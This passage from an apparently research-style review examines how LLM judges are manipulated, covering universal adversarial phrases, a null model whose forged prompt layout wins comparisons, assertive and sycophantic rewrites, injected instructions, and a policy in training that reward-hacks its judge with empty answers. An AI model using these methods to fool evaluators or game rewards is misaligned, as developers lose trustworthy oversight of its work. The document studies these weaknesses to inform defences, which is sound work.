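The opponent explanation has had no such test, but the appendix contains a hint. It separates comparisons by whether the opponent came from one of the two systems whose texts were used in the search. If the search had fitted the phrases too closely to those familiar opponents, the phrases should have worked better against them than against new ones. On SummEval consistency, texts from the other 14 systems gained 6.8 percentage points against familiar opponents and 6.9 against unfamiliar ones. Familiar opponents were slightly easier to beat on TopicalChat and slightly harder on SummEval overall. So the phrases carried over to new opponents reasonably well, but were weak against all of them, familiar or new. This leaves open the simpler version of the explanation, in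 which a text containing the phrase looks less good beside any ordinary text.

#### What if the judge just subtracts?

Comparing two texts would not automatically protect the judge from anything that inflates scores, although one might expect the inflation to cancel out. A short derivation, which is not in Raina and colleagues' paper, shows this.

Suppose the comparative judge privately gives text i a score sᵢ and text j a score sⱼ, and then decides by the difference:

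probability that i wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

If a phrase adds a fixed bonus d to the score of text i, the difference becomes sᵢ + d − sⱼ, so it rises by the full d. In the bread example, the judge gave the worse answer B a 30% chance, which corresponds to a difference of about −0.85. A phrase that adds 2 raises the difference to 1.15 and B's chance to 76%.

Asking in both orders doesn't help. A preference for the first position adds to B's difference in one order and subtracts from it in the other, but the bonus counts in B's favour both times. The bonus cancels only when both texts have the phrase:

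(sᵢ + d) − (sⱼ + d) = sᵢ − sⱼ

Then B is back to 30%.

If Flan-T5-XL had compared texts by subtracting their absolute scores, ranking by average win probability would have given the same order as ranking by score, and a phrase that took a text to the top in one format would have done so in the other. The actual ranks were 1.03 and 7.96, so the model must have been doing something else. This inference is a little indirect, because Raina and colleagues searched for phrases separately in each format. A cleaner test would try the phrase found against absolute scoring on the comparative judge.

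The subtraction model does hold, by construction, when a developer scores each answer alone and makes the higher-scoring one the winner of a preference pair. The Allen Institute built pairs from a judge's assessments of individual answers in this general way for Olmo 3. Such data lacks the protection that comparison gave in the 2024 experiment, even though it looks comparative. Reinforcement learning that rewards each answer by how far its absolute score exceeds the group's average lacks it too. Once every answer in the group contains the phrase, the phrase's bonus cancels and it stops spreading, but the reward does nothing to remove it.

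#### Accuracy, wording and training

Comparative scoring made Flan-T5-XL a better judge on SummEval overall, where its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.55, against 0.25 in absolute mode. A better judge may be less affected by an adversarial phrase, which might also explain why comparison looked robust, but the TopicalChat results count against this. There the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.39 and 0.36, yet the phrase achieved 14% of the possible gain under comparative scoring and 97% under absolute scoring.

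A more serious worry is that the two prompts were worded differently. For absolute scoring, Raina and colleagues used a long prompt with criteria, evaluation steps and a scale. Their comparative prompt only asked which summary was better on the given attribute. Format and wording therefore changed together, and wording alone can have a large effect. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks and 8 defences and found that robustness was highly sensitive to both the prompt template and the choice of model. Al Masoud and colleagues put the effect of the template at up to 40 percentage points. It is not known how much of the 2024 gap would remain if the two prompts matched more closely.

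Absolute scoring is not always fragile either. Raina and colleagues also attacked UniEval, which was trained specifically to assess summaries and scores each one alone. The four-word phrase aimed at its overall score worsened the average rank from 8.50 to 11.90. Only the fluency score was slightly vulnerable, with an average rank of 7.26.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, suggest that training can deliberately produce such resistance. They trained reward models and other scorers not to score an altered text above the original. Training on several kinds of alteration together gave stronger protection than training on any one kind, and it also improved ordinary accuracy. Reinforcement learning with the resulting reward models led to less reward hacking. Raina and colleagues had set retraining aside because it was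 expensive and could harm performance. That view now looks too pessimistic, at least for models that a developer trains as scorers anyway. A developer who prompts a commercial judge can't train it this way.

### A fixed reply that wins comparisons

Raina and colleagues conclude that choosing comparative over absolute scoring is an effective defence against the most threatening attacks. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) published evidence the same year, in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, that makes this hard to accept as a general rule. They submitted a "null model" to benchmarks that use an LLM judge. This model gives the same reply to every question and answers none of them.

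On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one written by GPT-4, replies containing only self-praise or a request for a high rating won less than 1% of the time. A meaningless string found by search also failed against this judge when used alone. Both results are consistent with the view that comparative scoring resists universal adversarial phrases.

Another kind of reply succeeded. It imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt, so that the judge lost track of which text it was supposed to compare. Zheng and colleagues designed it to win in both orders, by a different route in each. They then improved it with a searched prefix, using questions from a separate public dataset rather than the benchmark's own. The win rates against GPT-4's answers were:

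| Judge | Forged layout alone | With searched prefix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 59.5% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.4% | 86.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.2% | 91.6% |

The better-known figure of 86.5% for GPT-4 includes a correction for length, which happens to favour short replies.

The fixed reply isn't strictly a universal phrase. It is much longer, it replaces the answer instead of following it, and its forged layout contains an instruction. But the Llama-3 rows suggest that a searched string can beat comparative scoring, because the forged layout achieved almost nothing there until the search added its prefix. The reply also shows that an attack can succeed despite opposite demands in the two orders, which is another reason to doubt the order explanation.

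The same paper also attacked absolute scoring. On MT-Bench, where a GPT-4 judge marks answers out of ten, a fixed reply averaged 9.55, above the 8.96 of the best verified model at the time. Both formats could therefore fail completely, but the replies and questions differed from those on AlpacaEval, so the results don't show which format was more resistant.

According to Al Masoud and colleagues, Shi and colleagues reported in 2024 that text optimised to make a judge select a particular response succeeded 89–99% of the time, even though the judge was choosing among several candidates. Comparative scoring seems to stop weak attacks found with modest effort, but it is much less clear that it stops strong ones.

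How much the 2024 result shows depends partly on how thorough the search for phrases was. Raina and colleagues tried a second method, which used the model's internal gradients to improve finished phrases. It moved the comparative rank on SummEval overall only from 7.96 to 7.88. But it also made the phrase less effective against absolute scoring, where the rank went from 1.03 to 2.42, so it wasn't a hard test of comparative scoring. In their own experiments, Tamber and colleagues found that a small attack budget can make robustness look stronger than it is.

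### Evidence on newer judges

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have replicated the central comparison on current judges. A replication would search for short universal phrases against one model from 2025 or 2026, under both absolute and comparative scoring, and report both results on a common measure. Each of the newer studies does part of this.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) tested absolute scoring by inserting adversarial tokens into answers that a benchmark had marked as the worse of a pair, then having LMUnit-70B score them. The average score rose from 2.68 to 4.16 out of 5. The share of these answers that scored 4 or more, in effect the false-positive rate at that threshold, rose from 37.7% to 80.9%. The paper reports a baseline of 100 answers, but the percentages match 53, so the sample may be quite small. The judge also passed 38% of the rejected answers without any attack, so adversarial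 tokens don't explain all of its errors. Even so, the rise of 43 percentage points suggests that using a large judge isn't enough to protect absolute scoring from these tokens. In a related failure, some judges accept nearly empty answers as correct.

Two studies of models that rank search results do not compare absolute and comparative scoring. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) leaves out absolute scoring, and *The Ranking Blind Spot* tests only pairwise choices and two formats that present more than two texts at once.

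Yang and colleagues tested five fairly recent judges, including o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, with both absolute and comparative scoring, but their main comparison of attacks averages the two formats. In that comparison, a null-model reply raised scores by 0.42 to 1.09, depending on the judge, and their own style edits raised them by 1.35 to 2.01. These results show that newer judges can still be manipulated, but not which format is safer, because they combine points on a nine-point scale with wins and losses coded as numbers such as +1 and −1.

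Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, recommend comparative over absolute scoring. They drew partly on earlier literature, so their recommendation isn't wholly independent support for the 2024 finding.

The evidence on transfer is somewhat better, although it comes from related tasks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) searched on Qwen3-4B for strings that make an AI agent follow an attacker's instructions, then tested them on seven other models. The universal strings succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B, 36.0% on Qwen3-32B and 29.6% on Qwen3-235B. They succeeded 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

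If judges behave like agents in this respect, a phrase from a small open model is unlikely to work on a frontier judge from another company, but it may well work on a larger judge from the same family. This matters because developers use open judges. Qwen3 32B, for instance, scored the chat answers in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, and anyone can download the smaller Qwen3 models.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) gives a reason not to rely too much on that pattern. It tests judges that assess images as well as text. Inputs altered to fool a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also raised the scores given by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An older method tried in the same test often lowered GPT-5's scores, so when an attack fails to transfer, the reason may sometimes be a poor attack rather than a strong judge. Images give an attacker far more room for small changes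 than a few words do, so the result is limited evidence about phrases.

### Detecting a phrase by its oddness

An adversarial phrase looks strange at the end of a normal summary, so Raina and colleagues tried to detect it with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. They computed perplexity with Mistral-7B and flagged every text above a threshold. Their test set contained each text twice, once clean and once with a phrase added.

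They summarised the results with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really had a phrase) and recall (the share of texts with a phrase that the detector flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector's best F1 scores were between about 0.70 and 0.82, depending on the phrase. The paper describes this as fairly effective, but the lower end is close to useless. Half the texts had a phrase, so a detector that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The two-word phrase for SummEval overall scored 0.70, with a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.99, which means the detector flagged nearly every text. The printed F1 of 0.817 for a two-word continuity phrase doesn't match the precision and recall given for it, which produce about 0.74. The scores also use the thresholds that worked best on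 the test data, which a developer wouldn't know in advance.

Far fewer than half of the texts in training data would contain a phrase. The detector's best real result was a precision of 0.785 and a recall of 0.851, which on a balanced set means that it wrongly flags about 23% of clean texts. If 1,000 out of 100,000 texts contained the phrase, the detector would catch 851 of them but also flag about 23,000 clean ones, so fewer than 4% of the flagged texts would contain the phrase. A developer with plenty of data might accept that and discard everything flagged, but this would also remove unusual writing and leave in 149 texts with the phrase.

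An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a string that raises the score and also reads naturally. Raina and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier work on such adaptive attacks. Al Masoud and colleagues report that perplexity filters missed at least 70% of the attacks in experiments by Shi and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues computed perplexity over short stretches of text to catch local oddities, and set the threshold just high enough to let through all of GPT-4's normal answers. Their forged layout consists of ordinary words and punctuation, so it passed that filter without any search.

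## Manipulations that comparative scoring resists less well

A perplexity filter cannot detect that an answer has been rewritten in a more confident tone, because every word is ordinary. Comparative scoring resists adversarial phrases better than absolute scoring does, but it appears more vulnerable to this kind of rewriting. Tripathi and colleagues found that the rewriting reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases under comparative scoring and 9% under absolute scoring.

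### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

Suppose a developer tells a judge to assess answers to a prompt x by a criterion p. Someone turns answer y into answer y_f by adding a feature f that makes no difference to how well the answer meets p. Writing R for the judge's assessment, f has worked as a distractor feature if:

R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p)

So whether a feature is a distractor depends on the criterion. A confident tone doesn't affect whether an answer has three paragraphs, but it may well affect whether an advertisement is persuasive.

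Tripathi and colleagues tested assertiveness, prolixity (longer and more elaborate wording) and sycophancy (flattery and excessive politeness). One answer they rewrote was to a puzzle about how many people boarded a bus. It gave 15, but the correct number is 38. All three rewrites keep the wrong number. The assertive version calls it "indisputable", the prolix version describes it as deduced "upon meticulous examination", and the sycophantic version thanks the user for an interesting problem.

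The judges were Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-72B. They compared each pair of answers in both orders, with ties allowed, and gave absolute scores from 1 to 7. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT judges, partly because GPT models had written or edited the test answers. GPT judges also showed strong order effects, which the researchers couldn't average out in the same way without access to the models' probabilities.

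The IFEval-TweakSet dataset has 400 prompts that each combine a question with three formatting instructions a program can check. One prompt asks whether the Arctic is very cold for most of the year, and requires bullet points, more than five capitalised words and no "yes" or "no". GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all the instructions, then restyled them. The judge's prompt asked only about formatting, so the original and restyled answers deserved the same assessment, but the comparative judges still favoured the restyled ones. Assertiveness worked best on the larger judges, while the smaller ones often favoured prolixity.

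The other dataset was MT-Bench, which has 80 open-ended questions with answers from six older models. No program can check these answers. The researchers recorded which answer in a pair the judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini restyle the other one, and asked the judge again. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the restyled answer.

The table gives the share of ties on IFEval-TweakSet, where a tie is the correct verdict, and the share of flips on MT-Bench, averaged over the three styles.

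| Judge | Ties, absolute | Ties, comparative | Flips, absolute | Flips, comparative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.6% | 2.4% | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.2% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.5% | 6.5% | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.0% | 7.3% | 8.9% | 32.3% |

Model family mattered more here than judge size. Assertiveness alone flipped 42.5% of Llama-3.3-70B's comparisons but 25.5% of Qwen2.5-72B's, and larger judges were not reliably safer.

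A label that favours the more assertive of two equally good answers does limited harm, but the problem is more serious if the assertive answer is worse. Tripathi and colleagues tested this case too. They wrote answers that broke one, two or all three of the formatting instructions, and paired each with an answer that followed them all. Without restyling, the two larger judges generally identified the better answer under both absolute and comparative scoring, especially when the other answer broke several instructions. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, accuracy fell sharply under comparative scoring, mainly for answers that broke one or two instructions, but hardly changed under absolute scoring.

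This is the most convincing part of the study, because a program can establish which answer is better. But it covers only assertiveness, two judges and one narrow criterion, and the printed example, a camera advertisement, is flawed. The version meant to break two instructions still has the required keyword and quotation marks, so it seems to break only one, and its assertive rewrite drops the keyword. If this happened often, some of the assertive answers were worse than intended. That would have made the correct choice easier, so it wouldn't explain the comparative judges' errors.

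Tripathi and colleagues also restyled the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench to see whether the models would rise in the ranking. Under comparative scoring, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably. The changes were smaller under absolute scoring, where the bottom three were GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4. GPT-4 was much more capable than LLaMA-13B, so unless this is a misprint, the absolute ranking was poor, and it may have been stable only because the judge could hardly tell answers apart.

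### Are the measures fair to both formats?

A flip on MT-Bench means that the judge's preference changed, but the earlier preference may have been wrong. If the judge first preferred the worse answer, a flip caused by restyling the better one corrects the label. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a change in behaviour rather than accuracy. MT-Bench includes human preferences, so a stricter count could have included only flips away from the human choice.

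The experiment also lacks a control in which o3-mini paraphrases the losing answer without the distractor, which would have shown how many flips came from rewriting alone. o3-mini is far stronger than a model like Alpaca-13B and may have improved the writing in other ways, although it had instructions to leave facts and mistakes unchanged. Only the losing answer changed, so if rewriting alone flipped a close comparison, the flip would count as an effect of the distractor.

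When two answers are close in quality, a judge's verdict can change between runs even if neither answer is rewritten. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that pair. The same judges also scored each answer 50 times, and the average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can produce an apparent winner when the difference between two answers is weak or nonexistent.

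"Nonexistent" may be too strong. Yagubyan deliberately chose close pairs, and the answers averaged more than nine out of ten, which left little room for the scores to differ. A gap of 0.19 between two averages of 50 scores can also be real. One also can't subtract the 13.6% from Tripathi and colleagues' 35%, because they read the judge's probabilities instead of sampling a verdict each time. But Yagubyan's study does show that judges often pick a winner when their own scores are almost equal.

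#### A close pair of answers

Take two correct answers to the question of why bread goes stale faster in a refrigerator.

Answer C: "Starch in the crumb recrystallises faster in the cold, so refrigerated bread goes stale sooner."

Answer D: "Cold makes the starch in bread recrystallise more quickly, which is why it goes stale in the fridge."

Someone then makes D more assertive: "Without question, cold makes the starch in bread recrystallise more quickly, which is exactly why it goes stale in the fridge."

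In this invented example, the judge's expected score for C is 4.10 out of 5, and the new wording raises D's from 4.05 to 4.15. The judge compares the answers by subtracting these scores, as in the earlier subtraction model.

| | D as first written | D made assertive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score for D | 4.05 | 4.15 |
| Rounded score for D | 4 | 4 |
| Rounded score for C | 4 | 4 |
| Chance that D beats C | 48.8% | 51.2% |
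| Winner | C | D |

The judge has the same slight bias toward assertiveness in both formats, but the bias flips the comparison and leaves the rounded score unchanged. Rounding hides the small difference, whereas reducing the probability to a single winner magnifies it. Some of the gap between 35% and 9% could arise this way, even if style affects the judge equally strongly in both formats.

Tripathi and colleagues say they used expected scores. Two different texts would almost never get exactly the same expected score, so tie rates of 85–93% imply that they rounded the scores at some point or used the most probable whole number. A finer scale would produce fewer ties.

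When a developer builds preference pairs, it matters whether the training data keeps the judge's probability. Lee and colleagues trained their reward model on these probabilities, so a verdict of 51.2% for D would have trained it to score D only slightly higher. If the data records only that D won, this pair looks the same as one in which the judge was certain.

Rounding doesn't remove the bias from absolute scores either. If D had started at 4.45, the same edit would have raised it to 4.55, and its rounded score would have gone from 4 to 5. When expected scores are spread evenly, adding 0.1 to each raises one rounded score in ten by a whole point and leaves the rest unchanged. The average still rises by 0.1, but a developer who tried the edit on a handful of answers would probably see no effect.

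*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found manipulations that affected comparisons more than absolute scores among judges of recorded speech. Making a recording louder changed one judge's average score by 0.000, but the judge preferred the louder version in 59.1% of comparisons. Judges also preferred speech with richer content in 57–85% of comparisons, without consistently giving it higher scores. The judge that preferred louder recordings judged a sad tone worse in both formats, so its scores could change when an effect was large enough.

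Comparative judges apparently gave style more weight than absolute judges did, at least in the test where they preferred assertive answers that broke the formatting instructions. Coarse scores don't explain that preference. If both formats relied on the same underlying score, a stylistic advantage large enough to outweigh a broken instruction in a comparison would also have reversed the order of the absolute scores, but absolute scoring still ranked the better answer higher.

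Circular preferences are another sign that judges do more than subtract one fixed score from another when they compare two texts. In a separate test, Tripathi and colleagues found them in 10.8% of the cases they examined with Llama-3-8B and 7.6% with Llama-3-70B. A judge that only subtracts fixed scores can't produce them, so these judges' preferences must have depended partly on which two texts they saw together.

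### Why the findings don't rank the formats

Raina and colleagues found in 2024 that universal phrases did far more damage under absolute scoring than under comparative scoring. In other experiments, restyled answers did more damage under comparative scoring. Both results can be right, because the experiments used different manipulations, judges and measures of success.

A judge that compares a manipulated text with an ordinary one probably treats an odd string as a flaw and a confident tone as a merit. If so, comparison makes differences more noticeable, which weakens manipulations that the judge penalises but strengthens those it rewards. This would explain both findings, but nobody appears to have tested it by using both manipulations on the same judges.

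The two experiments had no judges in common. Tripathi and colleagues used more recent models than Raina and colleagues did, including two with at least 70 billion parameters. Any difference in how the judges responded to style could come from the models' size or training as much as from the scoring format.

The measures also treat closely bunched scores in opposite ways. In Raina and colleagues' rankings, even a small increase could move a summary above many others. On IFEval-TweakSet, bunched scores counted as ties, which made absolute scoring look robust. This difference can't be the full explanation, since one of the 2024 phrases raised scores by a full point, which would show up on either measure.

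The later experiment, on IFEval-TweakSet, is in one respect a better controlled comparison of absolute and comparative scoring, because the prompts for both told the judge to check every formatting instruction in turn and to ignore length. The 2024 prompts were much less alike. Still, neither finding shows which method is better in general. Text optimised against comparative judges has also won comparisons, and so have constant answers that ignore the question.

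#### Fifteen attacks in both formats

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* introduced RobustJudge, a benchmark that comes closer to a common test because it runs the same 15 attacks, many of them injected instructions, against the same judges in both formats. On translation tasks with five judges, average success rates ranged from about 60% to 72% under absolute scoring and from 4% to 35% under comparative scoring. The attacks include a version of Raina and colleagues' search, which succeeded in 7–57% of cases under absolute scoring and 3–35% under comparative scoring. The team limited the search steps to save computing time, so a longer search might have done better.

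The gap is weaker support for comparison than it appears, because the benchmark defines success differently in each format. Under absolute scoring, an attack succeeds if the change in the judge's score is greater than the change in an automatic measure of quality, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone adds junk to a translation, the judge's score might stay at 0.70 while the quality measure falls from 0.60 to 0.55. The benchmark counts that as a success, although the attacker gained nothing. Under comparative scoring, the attacked answer has to beat the dataset's reference translation, which is much harder.

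Comparative scoring also loses its advantage on some tasks, and an average over tasks would hide how much the results differ. When Qwen2.5-7B judged generated code, an attack that imitates a completed task succeeded 80% of the time under absolute scoring and 97.5% under comparative scoring. A combination of several injection methods against the same model judging code translation succeeded 93% of the time under absolute scoring and never under comparative scoring.

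RobustJudge also tested some defences with OpenChat-3.5 as an absolute judge. Changing how the text splits into tokens reduced the attacks' average success rate from about 60% to 17%, but the combined attack still succeeded every time. This defence can make a judge less accurate on honest answers. Filters based on perplexity were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. A language model asked whether someone had manipulated the answer was right 66% of the time.

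### How much the prompt template matters

The wording of a judge's prompt can matter as much as the choice of format. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* compared three widely used templates for comparative scoring (Vanilla, Arena-Hard and Google Vertex) with a fourth that the team optimised for robustness. The table shows the average success of three attacks on translation tasks.

| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimised |
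|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.0% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 61.7% | 44.3% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0% | 1.1% | 42.8% | 1.1% |

Llama's average was nearly 42 percentage points higher with Google Vertex than with Arena-Hard, which is presumably the basis for the 40-point figure that Al Masoud and colleagues give. For one attack, the result was 0% with Arena-Hard and 73% with Google Vertex.

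The Arena-Hard template has the judge write its own answer before it assesses the others, which gives it something to compare them with. The attacks had almost no effect on Llama and OpenChat with this template, but Mistral was more vulnerable with it than with any other. One attack on Mistral succeeded 37.5% of the time with the Vanilla template and 96.3% with Arena-Hard. The templates differ in several other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of writing an answer first.

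To make the optimised template, the team changed one part of the prompt at a time and kept what best resisted a single attack on Chinese-to-English translation, with OpenChat as the judge. The template worked well on Qwen and Mistral, and against attacks not used in the optimisation. On OpenChat, the judge it was tuned for, it did worse than Arena-Hard and Google Vertex, which average 2.08% and 3.06% in the paper's table. The team claims the opposite in the text, where these averages are given as 20.08% and 23.06%, but the results for the separate attacks agree with the table.

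A prompt template that protects one judge may therefore leave another vulnerable, so a developer who changes the judge model but keeps the prompt needs to test the combination again.

### Combining the two formats

Since each format has its own weaknesses, one option is to give an absolute judge something to compare the answer with. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-72B grade short answers to science questions, with a rubric and a correct reference answer in the prompt. They then replaced the students' answers with constant strings, such as "I don't know", requests for a good grade, and imitations of the grading format. The judge rejected more than 90% of these replacements in every group.

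That is encouraging, but Deng and colleagues report no matching test without the reference answer, so it isn't clear how much the reference contributed. "I don't know" is also easier to reject than a fluent wrong answer, and Deng and colleagues did not try strings found by search. The reference also caused some mistakes. When the whole answer was the word "solution", the judge sometimes credited the student with a justification taken from the reference.

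A reference can also be the opponent in every comparison, as in RobustJudge. A policy then can't win merely by sounding a little better than another weak answer. But a fixed opponent isn't enough, since Zheng and colleagues' constant reply won most of its comparisons with GPT-4's answers.

A developer can also use comparisons to train a judge that later gives absolute verdicts. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) started with answers labelled pass or fail. A language model wrote a counterpart to each answer with the opposite label, keeping the topic, style and length as similar as possible. Another model checked each pair in both orders. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on both the single answers and the pairs, but tested it only on single answers.

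Across six criteria, the average F1 score rose from 87.9 with training on single answers alone to 90.4 when matched pairs were added. Training on the pairs alone gave 75.9, barely above the untrained model's 74.5. Zangooei and colleagues explain that a matched pair shows the judge which difference decides the label. This might also make the judge less sensitive to style, but they measured accuracy on ordinary answers, not resistance to manipulation. Teaching that resistance directly would probably also require pairs in which the style changes and the label stays the same.

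According to Zangooei and colleagues, a judge called FairJudge is trained so that its scores and comparisons agree. A developer could also check for agreement without training, by scoring both answers, comparing them, and keeping the pair only if both methods favour the same answer. There seems to be no published test of this check against manipulation. It would probably stop many simple attacks, since a slight change of style often leaves the scores tied and a universal phrase often fails to win the comparison. It would also discard many close pairs. An attack that works on both scoring and comparison would still get through. The style edits that Yang and colleagues optimised for each answer may be such an attack, since they raised assessments averaged over the two formats.

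| Threat | Format with the better record | Strength of the evidence | Hybrids tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal phrase from a modest search | Comparative | Moderate for small judges from 2024 or earlier, weak for current ones | None |
| Assertive, prolix or sycophantic style | Absolute | Moderate: four open judges and two datasets, but no neutral rewrites | Training on matched pairs, tested only for accuracy (Zangooei and colleagues) |
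| Assertive style on a worse answer | Absolute | Moderate: the better answer is known, but there were only two judges and one criterion | None |
| Injected instructions | Varies with the task, judge and template | Weak: the measures of success differ between formats | Comparison with a reference translation, where attacks succeeded 4–35% of the time on average (*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*) |
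| Constant answer | Neither | Strong that both can fail, weak on which is safer | Absolute scoring with a rubric and reference answer, which rejected over 90% (Deng and colleagues) |
| Text optimised against the judge in use | Neither | Strong that both can fail, weak on which is safer | None |

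## When the model in training finds the judge's weak spot

An attacker has to search for text that fools a judge, such as a universal phrase, but a policy in training can come across it by accident. The policy writes many answers, the judge wrongly accepts a few, and training makes those few more likely.

### One step of GRPO

Most experiments on this problem use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the algorithms that compare each answer with others to the same prompt. A step has four parts:

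1. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, often eight.
2. The judge labels each answer. A pass-or-fail judge gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. A cap discourages large changes in a single step.

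With rᵢ for the reward of answer i, the third part is:

advantage of i = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Suppose the prompt is a difficult maths problem. Seven answers work through it and get it wrong, and the judge correctly rejects them. The eighth is only a heading that announces a solution, and the judge accepts it. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the empty answer gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.354 = 2.47, the same as a correct answer would have received in its place. Each of the other seven gets −0.35.

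If the judge accepts six of the eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of only 0.54. If it accepts all of them or none, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. A wrong acceptance therefore does the most damage when it is the only acceptance in its group.

After this step the policy is slightly more likely to write the heading and stop, so more groups contain that response. Once every response in every group is just the heading and the judge always accepts it, all the advantages are zero and training no longer changes the policy.

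### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report this happening in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, while they were training Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. They used REINFORCE, an older algorithm related to GRPO, with four answers per prompt and normalised rewards. The judge saw the question and a reference answer, so it only had to check whether the policy's answer matched the reference.

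During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its answers were the same short sentence introducing some reasoning, with nothing after it, and nearly all the rest were similar. The judge marked about 90% of these answers correct.

Nobody had searched for that opening or planted it in the training data. The judge was also ten times the size of the policy and had the right answer in its prompt, so neither a large judge nor a reference answer is enough to prevent this. Deng and colleagues gave the same judge model a reference answer and a rubric, and it rejected more than 90% of their constant replies. The two studies used different prompts, questions and replies, so it isn't clear what protected the judge in one and not the other.

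### How often judges accept empty answers

Zhao and colleagues then tested twelve judges with ten empty answers on five sets of questions that had reference answers. The empty answers were punctuation marks, a blank space, and stock openings in four languages. The table gives each judge's average false-positive rate, its rate for the worst combination of answer and question set, and its agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers. The agreement figure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect.

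| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not given |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
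| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not given |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people nearly as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted empty answers more than four times as often, a difference that a developer would have missed by comparing them on agreement alone. The prompt for the general-purpose models even included an instruction to reject any solution that was unclear or incomplete.

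Larger judges were not consistently safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the one with 0.5 billion parameters had the lowest false-positive rate, but it hardly agreed with people. The rate rose at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge solves the problem itself and then compares the reference answer with its own solution instead of with the policy's answer.

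Removing the question from the prompt provided a partial test of this explanation. The 72-billion-parameter judge's average rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, which fits the explanation well. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Removing the question is an easy remedy for maths, but many answers in other subjects make no sense without it.

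*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, by Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), includes similar figures for two judges released in 2026. The paper's prompt left out the question and included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a single meaningless symbol on 84.7% of 471 maths problems, but accepted none of the other 13 strings on more than 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no string on more than 1.5%.

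The newer judges look much better than Qwen2.5-72B, but they were tested with different prompts and strings, and both newer judges come from one developer. The average success rate of all 14 strings against Qwen3.6 would be only about 6%, but one string worked on most problems, and a policy needs only one to exploit the judge.

### The more accurate judge can be the easier one to exploit

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems. A program checked each answer first, and a small language model reviewed the answers the program rejected. In one run, the reviewer was a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In another, they first fine-tuned that model to verify answers, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on difficult cases.

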